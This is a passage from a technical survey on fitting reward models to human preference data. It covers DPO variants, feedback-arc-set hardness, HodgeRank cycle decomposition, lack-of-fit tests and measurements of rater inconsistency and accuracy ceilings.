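The proof covers large β and unlimited data. A real dataset of n comparisons has 2n values of δ, and a large network usually has many more than 2n parameters. If the gradients of the 2n responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large networks, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the restriction with a penalty on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero. Their experiments on these networks test an approximation that the proof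 does not fully cover.

They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP. One test used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on part of MMLU-Pro, with correct answers as the preferred responses, or on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences based on AI feedback. The table gives the share of questions the model then answered correctly.

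| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse in five of the ten subjects for which the paper lists results, including law and history. Training with AuxDPO improved it in all ten.

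The team also measured how often three models gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one, on MMLU-Pro and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8.2% relative to the untrained model, while training with AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. But IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, with a gain of 14.6% compared with 12.5%.

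Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO had a particularly clear advantage over DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters. This fits their explanation, since a model with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. But the tests do not isolate misspecification from other effects of the extra terms, and they do not measure, with either training set, how well AuxDPO works when human raters disagree.

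### Agnostic learning

In learning theory, a guarantee that does not assume a correct model is called agnostic. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) define it relative to a loss and a comparison set of functions T, called the touchstone class. Let opt(T) be the lowest expected loss that functions in T can reach or approach. For any positive ε and δ, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function whose expected loss is at most opt(T) + ε. The number of examples it uses may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

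The guarantee does not limit opt(T). In the three-rater example, let T be the six possible rankings and let the loss be the share of labels that a ranking gets wrong. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B all reach the lowest error, 4/9, so two learners can both meet the guarantee perfectly and disagree about which option is best.

Even finding the best member of a class T can take too much computation. When the labels are yes or no and the loss counts mistakes, Kearns and colleagues show that an efficient agnostic learner could also find a function in T that disagrees with the fewest labels in any dataset. Suppose the learner receives random draws from a dataset of m examples and must come within less than 1/m of the lowest error. Each disagreement adds 1/m to the error, so the function it returns must have the fewest possible disagreements.

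Kearns and colleagues linked agnostic learning to learning from data in which an adversary has corrupted some examples. Efficient methods that tolerate much corruption were known only for very limited classes of rules, and they took this as evidence against efficient agnostic learning in general. They gave further evidence of hardness even for conjunctions, a simple class of rules that output yes only if every condition on a list holds.

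### The ranking with the fewest contradictions

Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is known as the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, and the task is to find the smallest set of arrows whose reversal removes every loop. The remaining arrows agree with some ranking, and the reversed ones are the comparisons that contradict it. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) describes the problem as ranking chess players after a tournament with as few upsets as possible.

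The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Trying every ranking is impractical, since 20 options already have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Loops also share arrows, so the best way to break one depends on the others.

Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences is hard because a known NP-hard problem can be rewritten in this form. In that problem, a museum wants to hire as few guards as possible, and each corridor joins two rooms and needs a guard in at least one of them. Each room X becomes two options, X₁ and X₂, with X₁ preferred to X₂. Each corridor between X and Y adds two preferences, X₂ over Y₁ and Y₂ over X₁, which complete the loop X₁, X₂, Y₁, Y₂, X₁. Contradicting the preference for X₁ over X₂ breaks the loop of every corridor that meets X,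 just as a guard in X covers all those corridors. Contradicting a corridor preference is never more useful, because every loop through it also passes through a room's own pair. The fewest possible contradictions therefore equal the fewest possible guards, so a fast way to find the best ranking would also solve the guard problem quickly.

The museum example leaves many pairs uncompared, as real preference data do. Alon, in *Ranking tournaments*, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo, in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*, separately proved that the general problem remains NP-hard even when every pair is compared. In that case, however, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's method can get as close as desired to the minimum in polynomial time, though the time grows as the required accuracy increases.

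Cross-entropy avoids the hard problem by replacing the count of contradictions with a smooth penalty. With one free score per option, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and gradient descent can find the best scores efficiently. However, these scores may not give the ranking with the fewest contradictions. Among the 100 raters above, A-B-C contradicts 99 of the 300 individual preferences, the fewest possible. The best cross-entropy fit ranks the options B-A-C, which contradicts 101.

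The small difference in that example is not entirely luck. *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* proves a limit on how far the number of contradictions can exceed the minimum when options are ordered by their total win probability. The cross-entropy fit produces this same order, called the Borda order, when all pairs are equally common and each option has its own free score, so the limit applies to it too. The limit may not hold for a neural network. Its loss is convex in the scores but not in the parameters that produce them, so training may stop at a setting that is not the best-in-class fit.

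## How can noise be told from a model that is too narrow?

Asking for the same judgement more than once separates noise from misfit. Two ratings of one answer can differ only because of noise, since the model receives the same input and makes the same prediction both times. If the average of many ratings still differs from that prediction, noise can't explain the gap.

### Pure error and lack of fit

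Suppose a model predicts ratings from a single feature x and can only draw a straight line. Two people rate each of three items.

| x | Ratings | Average | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 4 |

The line with the smallest squared error is flat, because the averages at the two ends are equal. Its squared errors add up to 14, which statisticians split into two parts. Pure error is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the average for its item. Only the first item's ratings differ from each other, so pure error is 1 + 1 = 2. Lack of fit is the sum of the squared distances between the averages and the line, counted once per rating, which gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 12.

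No function of x can remove the pure error, because any such function predicts the same value for both ratings of an item. A curve through the three averages would remove all the lack of fit.

However, averages of noisy ratings would stray from the line somewhat even if a straight line were correct. The F-test allows for this by dividing each part by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can vary. Pure error has 3 degrees of freedom (six ratings minus three averages), and lack of fit has 1 (three averages minus the line's two parameters), so F = (12 / 1) / (2 / 3) = 18. If the true averages lay on a line, and the noise were normal with the same variance for every item, F would be 18 or more only 2.4% of the time.

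If three items get one rating each, say 3, 6 and 3, the squared error is 6 and there is nothing to compare it with. The true averages might follow a curve with no noise at all, or a flat line with noise of about 2.4 points.

The repeated ratings also have to be independent, because a rater who repeats a remembered answer makes the estimate of pure error too small. If one harsh rater supplies both ratings of an item, the harshness lowers the item's average and counts as lack of fit. Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three judgements of each comparison that agreed best. A noise estimate based on those three alone would be too low, which would make it too easy to conclude that the model is too narrow.

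### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes HodgeRank, a method that makes a similar split for comparisons. It starts with a number for each pair that measures how strongly raters prefer one option to the other, such as the log-odds. It then finds the scores whose differences are closest to these numbers in squared error, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The scores can't explain the remainder, which is the cyclic part.

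Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. As in the equal-weight method described earlier, each option's score is then its average log-odds, which is 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
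| A over C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The cycle sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the method spreads it evenly, with 0.5 on each pair in the direction A over B, B over C, C over A. The squares of the observed values add up to 2.25. The score differences contribute 1.5 of this and the cyclic part contributes 0.75, or one third.

The squares add up exactly because the two parts are perpendicular. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) shows that the split needs only linear algebra. Score differences always cancel when added around a loop, and any two linear operations that cancel in this way give a perpendicular split.

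The preferences in this example have a cyclic part but do not form a cycle. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 62% of the time, so the majority preferences and the fitted scores both rank them A, B, C. The Bradley-Terry model still cannot reproduce these rates, because the first two would require A to beat C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). A large enough cyclic part would outweigh the scores and turn the majority preferences into a cycle.

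Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small residual means the scores account for most of the variation in the preferences. If the residual is large, they conclude that the data may have no reasonable overall ranking.

Even then, part of the ranking may be usable. When most of the inconsistency lies in small loops among similar options, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may mean little while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is still sound. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food lovers who disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

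Checking only triples of options can miss an inconsistency. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and the first option wins each time with log-odds of 1. The cycle sum is 4, but raters haven't compared all three pairs in any triple. If they also compared A with C, the cycle sums of the two resulting triangles would add up to 4, so at least one would be nonzero.

### How large a cyclic part can noise produce?

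Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles can be a real feature of preferences, not just the result of errors. But noise alone almost always leaves some cyclic part, so the certificate needs a threshold. Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests that supply one in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. The tests apply to numerical comparisons, such as the winning margin in a game or a rater's judgement of how much better one response is. They assume that each result is a fixed average for the pair plus independent noise with variance σ².

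Suppose the three values in the table above are average margins instead of log-odds, each from m comparisons, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The cycle sum then has a variance of 3/m. With four comparisons per pair, its standard deviation is 0.87, and noise alone would produce a cycle sum of at least 1.5 in either direction about 8% of the time. With sixteen per pair, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the chance is about 0.05%.

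With more options, the basic test squares the residual on each pair, multiplies the square by the number of comparisons of that pair, and adds up the results. This is the lack of fit from the ratings example, with pairs in place of items. If raters compare E different pairs of K options and the comparisons link all the options, it has E − K + 1 degrees of freedom, which is also the number of independent loops.

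When the comparisons form no loops, the scores always fit perfectly, however many options there are, as they did earlier when nobody compared C with A. We can give one option a score of zero and follow the comparisons outwards. Each comparison leads to one new option, whose score we can choose to match the observed value. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests can't detect any lack of fit in this case.

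Their most useful result here concerns a large number of options in which raters compare every pair m times. As the number of options grows,

mean squared residual → ψ² + σ²/m,

where ψ² is the mean square of the cyclic part of the true preferences. The first term is misspecification and the second is noise. If ψ² is 0.25 and σ² is 4, the mean squared residual is about 4.25 with one comparison per pair, 1.25 with four and 0.5 with sixteen. Further comparisons of the same pairs bring it closer to 0.25 but never below.

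If each pair is compared m times, with m at least 2, the variation between the repeated results gives an estimate of the noise variance σ². Subtracting the estimate of σ²/m from the mean squared residual gives an estimate of the misspecification. With only one comparison per pair, a mean squared residual of 4.25 could come entirely from noise with a variance of 4.25.

The developer can get around this by already knowing σ², or by knowing which options the model is likely to fit badly. If these suspect options are known, the residual among the other options gives an estimate of the noise, and the test checks whether the residual among the suspect options is larger. Singh and Davidov simulated this with six known suspects among 30 to 200 options. When a third to a half of the pairs had one comparison each and the rest had none, the test detected the misfit 31% to 55% of the time. They acknowledge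 that the suspects are usually unknown and that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

### Cycles that are too rare to find

The test can miss a few cycles among many consistent comparisons. Because ψ² is an average over all pairs, a fixed number of cycles contributes less to it as the number of options grows. The chance variation in the mean squared residual also shrinks, with a standard deviation of about 2σ²/(mK) when the noise is normal, but too slowly to compensate. Singh and Davidov show that if the strength of the cycles is limited, the number of cyclic triples must grow at least in proportion to the number of options for the test to detect them.

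For example, suppose raters compare every pair of 1,000 options twice, and the noise is normal with a known variance of 1. Each cyclic triple adds 1 to the preference on each of its three pairs, and no two cyclic triples share a pair. By the variance formula, if there are about 270 cyclic triples, a test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting a problem. That is a tiny share of the 166 million possible triples, but the test requires 999,000 comparisons. With only ten cyclic triples, the chance of detection would barely exceed the 5% false alarm rate.

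A test detects misfit much more often when it uses all the information in the comparisons. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, the new test detected the misfit 82% of the time. The traditional test, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, detected it only 8% of the time. That test counts the triples in which majority preferences form a cycle and ignores the size of the margins.

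Concentrating the comparisons on fewer pairs also makes misfit easier to detect, provided that the cycle lies among the pairs that raters compare often. In another simulation, each pair in a single cyclic triple had 20 comparisons, while most other pairs had between zero and five. A test that used every pair detected the misfit 11% of the time, compared with 68% for a test that used only pairs with about ten or more comparisons.

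### Nine seasons of basketball

Singh and Davidov applied their basic test to nine National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons, each with 30 teams. The test rejected the model that gives each team a single score in every season. The p-value, which is the chance of a residual at least as large as the one observed if that model were correct, was below 0.001 in eight seasons and 0.045 in the other.

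The teams in the cycles changed a lot from year to year. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. When Singh and Davidov used one season's cyclic teams as the suspects for the following season, the test usually had a low rejection rate.

This turnover could mean that the real cycles are short-lived, but it may also be partly due to how the teams were picked out. The method selects triples in which each team won at least half of its games against the next. NBA teams meet only a few times a season, so many such triples arise by chance. The overall test is more reliable because it combines all the pairs, but it still assumes that each pair has one expected margin all season. Injuries and trades break that assumption and could leave a residual even if no matchup was cyclic at any moment.

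### Testing the Bradley-Terry model

Most preference data record only which response won. Singh and Davidov adapt their statistic to such data by comparing each option's observed share of wins with the Bradley-Terry prediction, but they do not find this fully satisfactory because it does not account for the labels being binary.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, use wins and losses to test the fit of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each score r written as a positive strength e^r. They measure misfit, up to constant factors, by the root-mean-square gap between the true win probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. They ask how large this gap must be for there to be a test whose worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection add up to at most one half.

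The smallest gap that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of comparisons per pair. Quadrupling either n or k halves this gap. More options help because the number of pairs grows with n², while the number of scores grows only with n. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this rate when raters compare every pair. For incomplete but well-connected sets of comparisons, they prove only that their own test achieves it. The result does not include the constant of proportionality, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

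The test estimates the squared gap between a true probability p and a prediction q, which is p² − 2pq + q². This requires an estimate of p², the probability that two independent raters both prefer a given option. If Z of k raters prefer it, the share of rater pairs in which both do is Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)), which equals p² on average. A single rater forms no pairs, so the test uses only pairs of options with at least two comparisons.

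Makur and Singh set a threshold using the fact that a Bradley-Terry model makes every loop equally likely in both directions. But for the three raters in the earlier example, the majority's loop is eight times as likely as its reverse, and the logarithm of this ratio is the cycle sum. The procedure finds loops in the data, then repeatedly reverses them at random and recalculates the test statistic. This shows how large the statistic tends to be when both directions are equally likely. The data fail the test if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones.

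Makur and Singh tried this on one-day cricket matches between eight national teams, and the data failed the test over most of the periods they examined. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which a single score per team leaves out. For 15 American football teams, the model fitted much better over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, as expected if teams get stronger or weaker over the years.

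Neither explanation involves a cycle in the teams' abilities. Human preferences could fail such a test for equally ordinary reasons, such as raters favouring the response shown first or their instructions changing halfway through the project. Random labelling mistakes can also turn a cycle sum of zero into a nonzero one. A failed test shows that fixed scores do not explain the labels, but finding out why requires more information about how people produced them.

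### Why a good fit to preference data is weak evidence

Preference data for reward models usually contain no loops (such as A compared with B, B with C, and C with A), because few responses appear in more than one comparison. A model that could give each response any score could therefore fit any preference probabilities on these pairs. Having several raters judge each pair would show how noisy the labels are, but it would not create the loops needed to test whether a single score per response is too narrow a model.

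Even so, repeated labels on isolated pairs can reveal that the features are too coarse. In the earlier drug-dose example, the model can't predict that more than 52.5% of raters prefer the safe answer. If 19 out of 20 raters choose it, the model is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of 19 or more doing so would be only about 1 in 20,000 if the model were right. A single label for the safe answer wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model gives that outcome a probability of 52.5%.

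Pairs derived from one rater's scores can never form a cycle. Some datasets are built this way, with developers asking a rater to score several responses and then turning the scores into pairs. Four responses give six pairs and four triangles, but the score differences around each triangle always add up to zero. If a rater gives three of the responses 5, 3 and 2, for example, the differences are 2, 1 and −3. Even the rater with cyclic preferences in the earlier summaries example would look perfectly consistent after scoring all three.

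Some ways of combining several raters' scores can bring cycles back. If everyone scores every response, the average differences still add up to zero around a loop, but majority votes can form a cycle, as the three raters show. If different people score different pairs, the average differences may not add up to zero, and the cycle may then reflect who rated which pair.

The shortage of loops is specific to how developers collect preferences between responses. In the Netflix film ratings that Jiang and colleagues discuss, over 99% of the possible ratings are missing, yet fewer than 0.22% of film pairs have no viewer who rated both. Chatbot Arena has an average of about 200 comparisons for each possible pair of language models, so researchers could test whether a single score per model fits the votes. But such a score averages over many prompts and responses, so a good fit would be little evidence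 that a reward model can score individual responses.

Loops are still somewhat informative when each pair has only one label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a loop among three responses is equally likely in either direction. The product of the two directions' probabilities is p(1 − p) multiplied over the three pairs, which is at most (1/4)³, so each direction has a probability of at most 1/8. On average, therefore, at most a quarter of triangles should be loops. For preferences like those of the three raters, a third are. Detecting this difference at the 5% level with a probability of 80% requires about 180 separate triangles. In real data, however, one response is often clearly better than the other two, so loops can be much rarer than a quarter even when the Bradley-Terry model fails.

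A developer with an existing dataset can also train a second network to predict the winner from both responses together, which lets it represent a cycle. If this network reliably achieves a lower loss than the reward model on new comparisons, the difference can't be due to noise, since the noise floor is the same for both. The reward model may have done worse because of limited data or unfinished training, so the result does not prove that its model class is too narrow. If the second network does no better, it may have failed to learn the cycles.

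### What a dataset would need

To detect that no score can fit the ratings, a developer needs at least three responses to the same prompt, direct comparisons of all three pairs and more than one independent judgement of each pair. The developer should assign raters to pairs at random, because if one team compares A with B and another compares B with C, a difference between the teams can look like a cycle. It also helps to randomise the order of the responses and to keep each individual label with the rater's identity, the display order and the date.

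The number of labels needed to detect a cycle depends on how strong the cycle is and how much the raters disagree. With n votes on a pair, the estimated log-odds have a variance of roughly 1 / (np(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a vote favors the first response. For the three raters' preferences, where the cycle sum is 2.08, about 25 votes on each pair, or 75 for the prompt, give an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at the 5% level. The HodgeRank example has a cycle sum of 1.5 and needs about 50 votes on each pair, or 150 for the prompt, to give the same chance.

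Checking for cycles across a whole dataset takes far fewer labels per prompt than checking a single prompt. Suppose raters compare three responses to each prompt, scoring how much better one is than another on a numerical scala. The scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of one point, and every pair has a cyclic part of a quarter of a point. Two judgements per pair are too few to find the cycle in any one prompt, but the developer can average the squared cyclic part over all the prompts and subtract the noise's contribution, estimated from the repeated judgements. About 140 prompts, or 840 judgements, then give an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the 5% level. The test can detect cycles in the group of prompts but can't identify which prompts have them.

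If the same people judge all three pairs, the developer can check whether a cycle appears only when their choices are pooled. If so, adding the rater's identity to the model's inputs can remove it. Spacing out the three comparisons would limit the effect of memory.

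## How much do human raters contradict themselves and each other?

Few preference datasets include two ratings of the same question by the same person, so most evidence on how raters contradict themselves comes from accidental repeats and reworded questions. Disagreement between raters is easier to measure, because a developer only has to show several people the same pair.

### The same rater, asked again

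*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score language models' replies on a 100-point scale. It reports 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

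These cases show how far a score can move but not how often it does, because the team examined only repeats with a large gap. For PRISM more broadly, the team reports in one table that 19.9% of 683 similar pairs differ by at least 15 points, and in another that about 55% of 43,933 do. Neither rate measures self-contradiction alone, because a rater may reasonably give different replies different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower rate had identical replies, and the team matched the larger set by the similarity of the prompts, so the replies there may differ too.

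Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to raters who had no real view, as with the greeting, and 14 to views that raters formed on the spot. For example, one rater saw a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice and scored it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness and one like a real but unsettled opinion. This sorting relies on the team's judgement, but it doesn't affect what a reward model can learn, because if the model's input is the same both times, the variation is label noise whatever its cause.

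Rewording a question is different, because the wording is part of the model's input. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. One of the researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

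In one of these pairs, about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. A reward model can learn that shift and would then score the two requests differently. In another pair, about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were only one point apart. The changes largely cancelled out, so for the model they are mostly noise.

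The paper claims that removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It measures inconsistency by dividing the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of the same annotator's ratings on randomly chosen prompts. This measure does not use repeated questions. Someone who always gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a plan for stealing them would therefore look inconsistent, even though their ratings never change, because both prompts concern privacy.

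The filter also removed half the annotators, and those who remained gave ratings 13 points higher on average than those removed. Ratings from a stricter group will push some borderline prompts over the threshold for "harmful", whether or not the other group's ratings were noise. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

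### Ratings against rankings

People can also contradict themselves when the format of the question changes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research from 1971 in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for this in judgements of a language model's responses. Four people compared each of 500 pairs of responses, and four people scored each response from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons 58% of the time.

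That figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people, because 13 annotators gave the scores and a different 13 made the comparisons. Only an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did both tasks, and its scores disagreed with its comparisons 59.4% of the time. Both formats allowed ties, and the disagreements tended to involve responses that annotators saw as close in quality.

The rating format can also affect which reward model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared responses directly, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. So even a reward model that perfectly predicts one kind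 of answer may have residual error on the other.

### Several raters on one pair

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons of AI-generated graphic designs from ten professional designers, split into two groups of five. Four image generators each produced a design for every prompt, and all five designers in a group compared all six pairs. The dataset covers nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. The table shows how the five votes on a pair split.

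| Split of the five votes | Designers | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

These splits imply that two designers agree on a pair 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Agreement ranges from about 55% for colour harmony to 61% for whether the image contains the text the prompt asked for. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply higher agreement, about 65%, among raters of images from the four strongest generators in HPSv2, a dataset of more photographic images.

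The designers' disagreement could come from slips or from lasting differences in taste. Asking the same designers twice would help separate the two, but Zhu and colleagues don't report doing this.

Slips should also produce cycles within one designer's answers, but the team found none in the released data. If designers had made each comparison independently and slipped only 1% of the time, about 100 of the dataset's 3,600 sets of six comparisons would contain a cycle. Designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so they may have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones.

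The evidence of lasting differences between designers is clearer in how they judged errors. Each designer also checked 320 images for content that did not belong there. The share marked as having a major error ranged from 3% to 26% across designers, far more variation than chance would produce with that many images. A model given the rater's identity could learn each designer's threshold, but for any other model these differences are label noise.

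When a dataset records only one preference per pair, researchers sometimes check the labels against a model's judgments. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model that gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Some of the labels that both models disagreed with may be mistakes, but the models may also judge helpfulness similarly to each other and differently from the raters.

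### How often do majorities form cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle in the majority preferences becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each of m raters independently draws a ranking of n responses. Each response has a positive weight λ, and a rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If m and n are at least three and all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, then

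P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n).

The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights, but not on n.

A simple case shows why the probability rises so quickly. Suppose three raters each rank the responses at random. For any three responses, the majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide 120 responses into 40 non-overlapping groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)⁴⁰, or about 10%. The chance of a cycle somewhere among the 120 responses is therefore at least about 90%. The actual chance is higher, because this calculation checks only 40 of the 280,840 possible triples.

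A reward model can exactly reproduce the preference probabilities in Liu and colleagues' model, although they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. In their model, a rater prefers A to B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), which is the Bradley-Terry model with r = log λ. Majority cycles arise only because few people vote. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, three raters produce a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, while a panel of 101 almost never does.

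The theorem's implications for reward learning therefore depend on whose preferences the model should follow. If it should follow only the three raters, no reward can represent the cycle in their majority preferences. If the raters are a sample from a larger population, the cycle is sampling noise, and a reward can still represent the population's preferences.

Published cycle rates for human judgements of model output are scarce. In TASTE, the majority preferences of the five designers formed a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, with an average of 11.7%. Random rankings of four options would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time. For the four generators from HPSv2, the rate was 6.0%. Both datasets contain images, so they are weak evidence of how often cycles occur in judgements of text. With only five votes on each pair, many of these cycles could be due to chance, which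 is why the tests described earlier need repeated judgements of the same pairs.

The low cycle rates are weak evidence about whether the designers fall into two groups, although Zhu and colleagues argue that they rule out groups with incompatible tastes. A majority cycle requires at least three different rankings. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the majority preferences follow the first ranking and there is no cycle.

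### How accurate could a model be?

When raters disagree this much, no model can match every label, and an accuracy of 61% may be poor or excellent. Zhu and colleagues calculate two ceilings for predicting the majority vote of five designers. The first is the average share of designers on the majority side:

1 × 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.6 × 0.466 = 0.741.

They call this the leave-one-out ceiling and interpret it as a single designer's accuracy. The second ceiling assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on 3–2 pairs:

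0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.466 = 0.767.

The leave-one-out formula overstates accuracy because it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69. Comparing each designer only with the other four corrects this. In a 3–2 split, the other four are tied 2–2 for each designer in the majority, and split 3–1 against each designer in the minority. If a tie counts as half a match, the average accuracy on these pairs is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The overall figure falls from 0.741 to 0.60, and the coin tossers' score falls to 0.5, which is chance level.

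A model can also be more accurate than any single rater. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A in every pair. Two raters then agree 58% of the time, and a rater outside a panel of five matches the panel's majority 63% of the time. A model that always predicts A matches 70% of individual votes and 84% of the panels' majority votes, because individual tastes and slips don't affect its predictions. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites earlier simulations by Richie and colleagues, which also showed that a model's accuracy can exceed the agreement between annotators.

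The true ceiling depends on how preferences vary from pair to pair, which five votes per pair are too few to determine. If each panel were a random sample of five raters, either of the following populations would produce the splits in TASTE to within a tenth of a percentage point.

| | Many toss-ups | Few toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Even on 53.4% of pairs, 78.6% to 21.4% on the rest | Unanimous on 3.6% of pairs, 67.4% to 32.6% on the rest |
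| One more rater's accuracy | 61% | 62% |
| Best possible model's accuracy | 70% | 81% |

So neither 0.741 nor 0.767 is a reliable ceiling on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues warn that an accuracy above 0.78 probably means that test data has leaked into training, but in the second population a perfect model would reach 0.81 without any leak. The ceiling could be even higher in TASTE itself, because each group has the same five designers throughout, and a model could learn their particular tastes.

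The best model that the team trained on TASTE reached 61.1% on held-out comparisons, about as accurate as one more designer would be. It reads both images together and so can represent a cycle, while the best model that scores each image separately reached 58.3%. This is the kind of comparison suggested earlier for detecting a model that is too narrow, but here it is weak evidence that a single score per image was the problem. Most of the gain came from pairs on which the designers split 3–2, and accuracy on the unanimous pairs fell from 67.7% to 65.3%.

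### What few raters do to the estimate

Having few raters also makes the noise floor look too low and the accuracy ceiling too high, because small panels look more unanimous than the population. Suppose the true preference on every pair is 2/3, so the noise floor is 0.637, and a developer estimates it from three votes per pair. A third of the time the raters are unanimous, and the estimate is zero. Otherwise they split 2–1, and the estimate is 0.637. The average estimate is 0.42, so a model that predicts perfectly would appear to have an excess loss of 0.21.

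Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimate was 25.8% taking the annotators' votes at face value and 39.1% using an estimator designed for small samples. Treating some of the disagreement as annotators' mistakes lowered the 25.8% figure to 19.7%.

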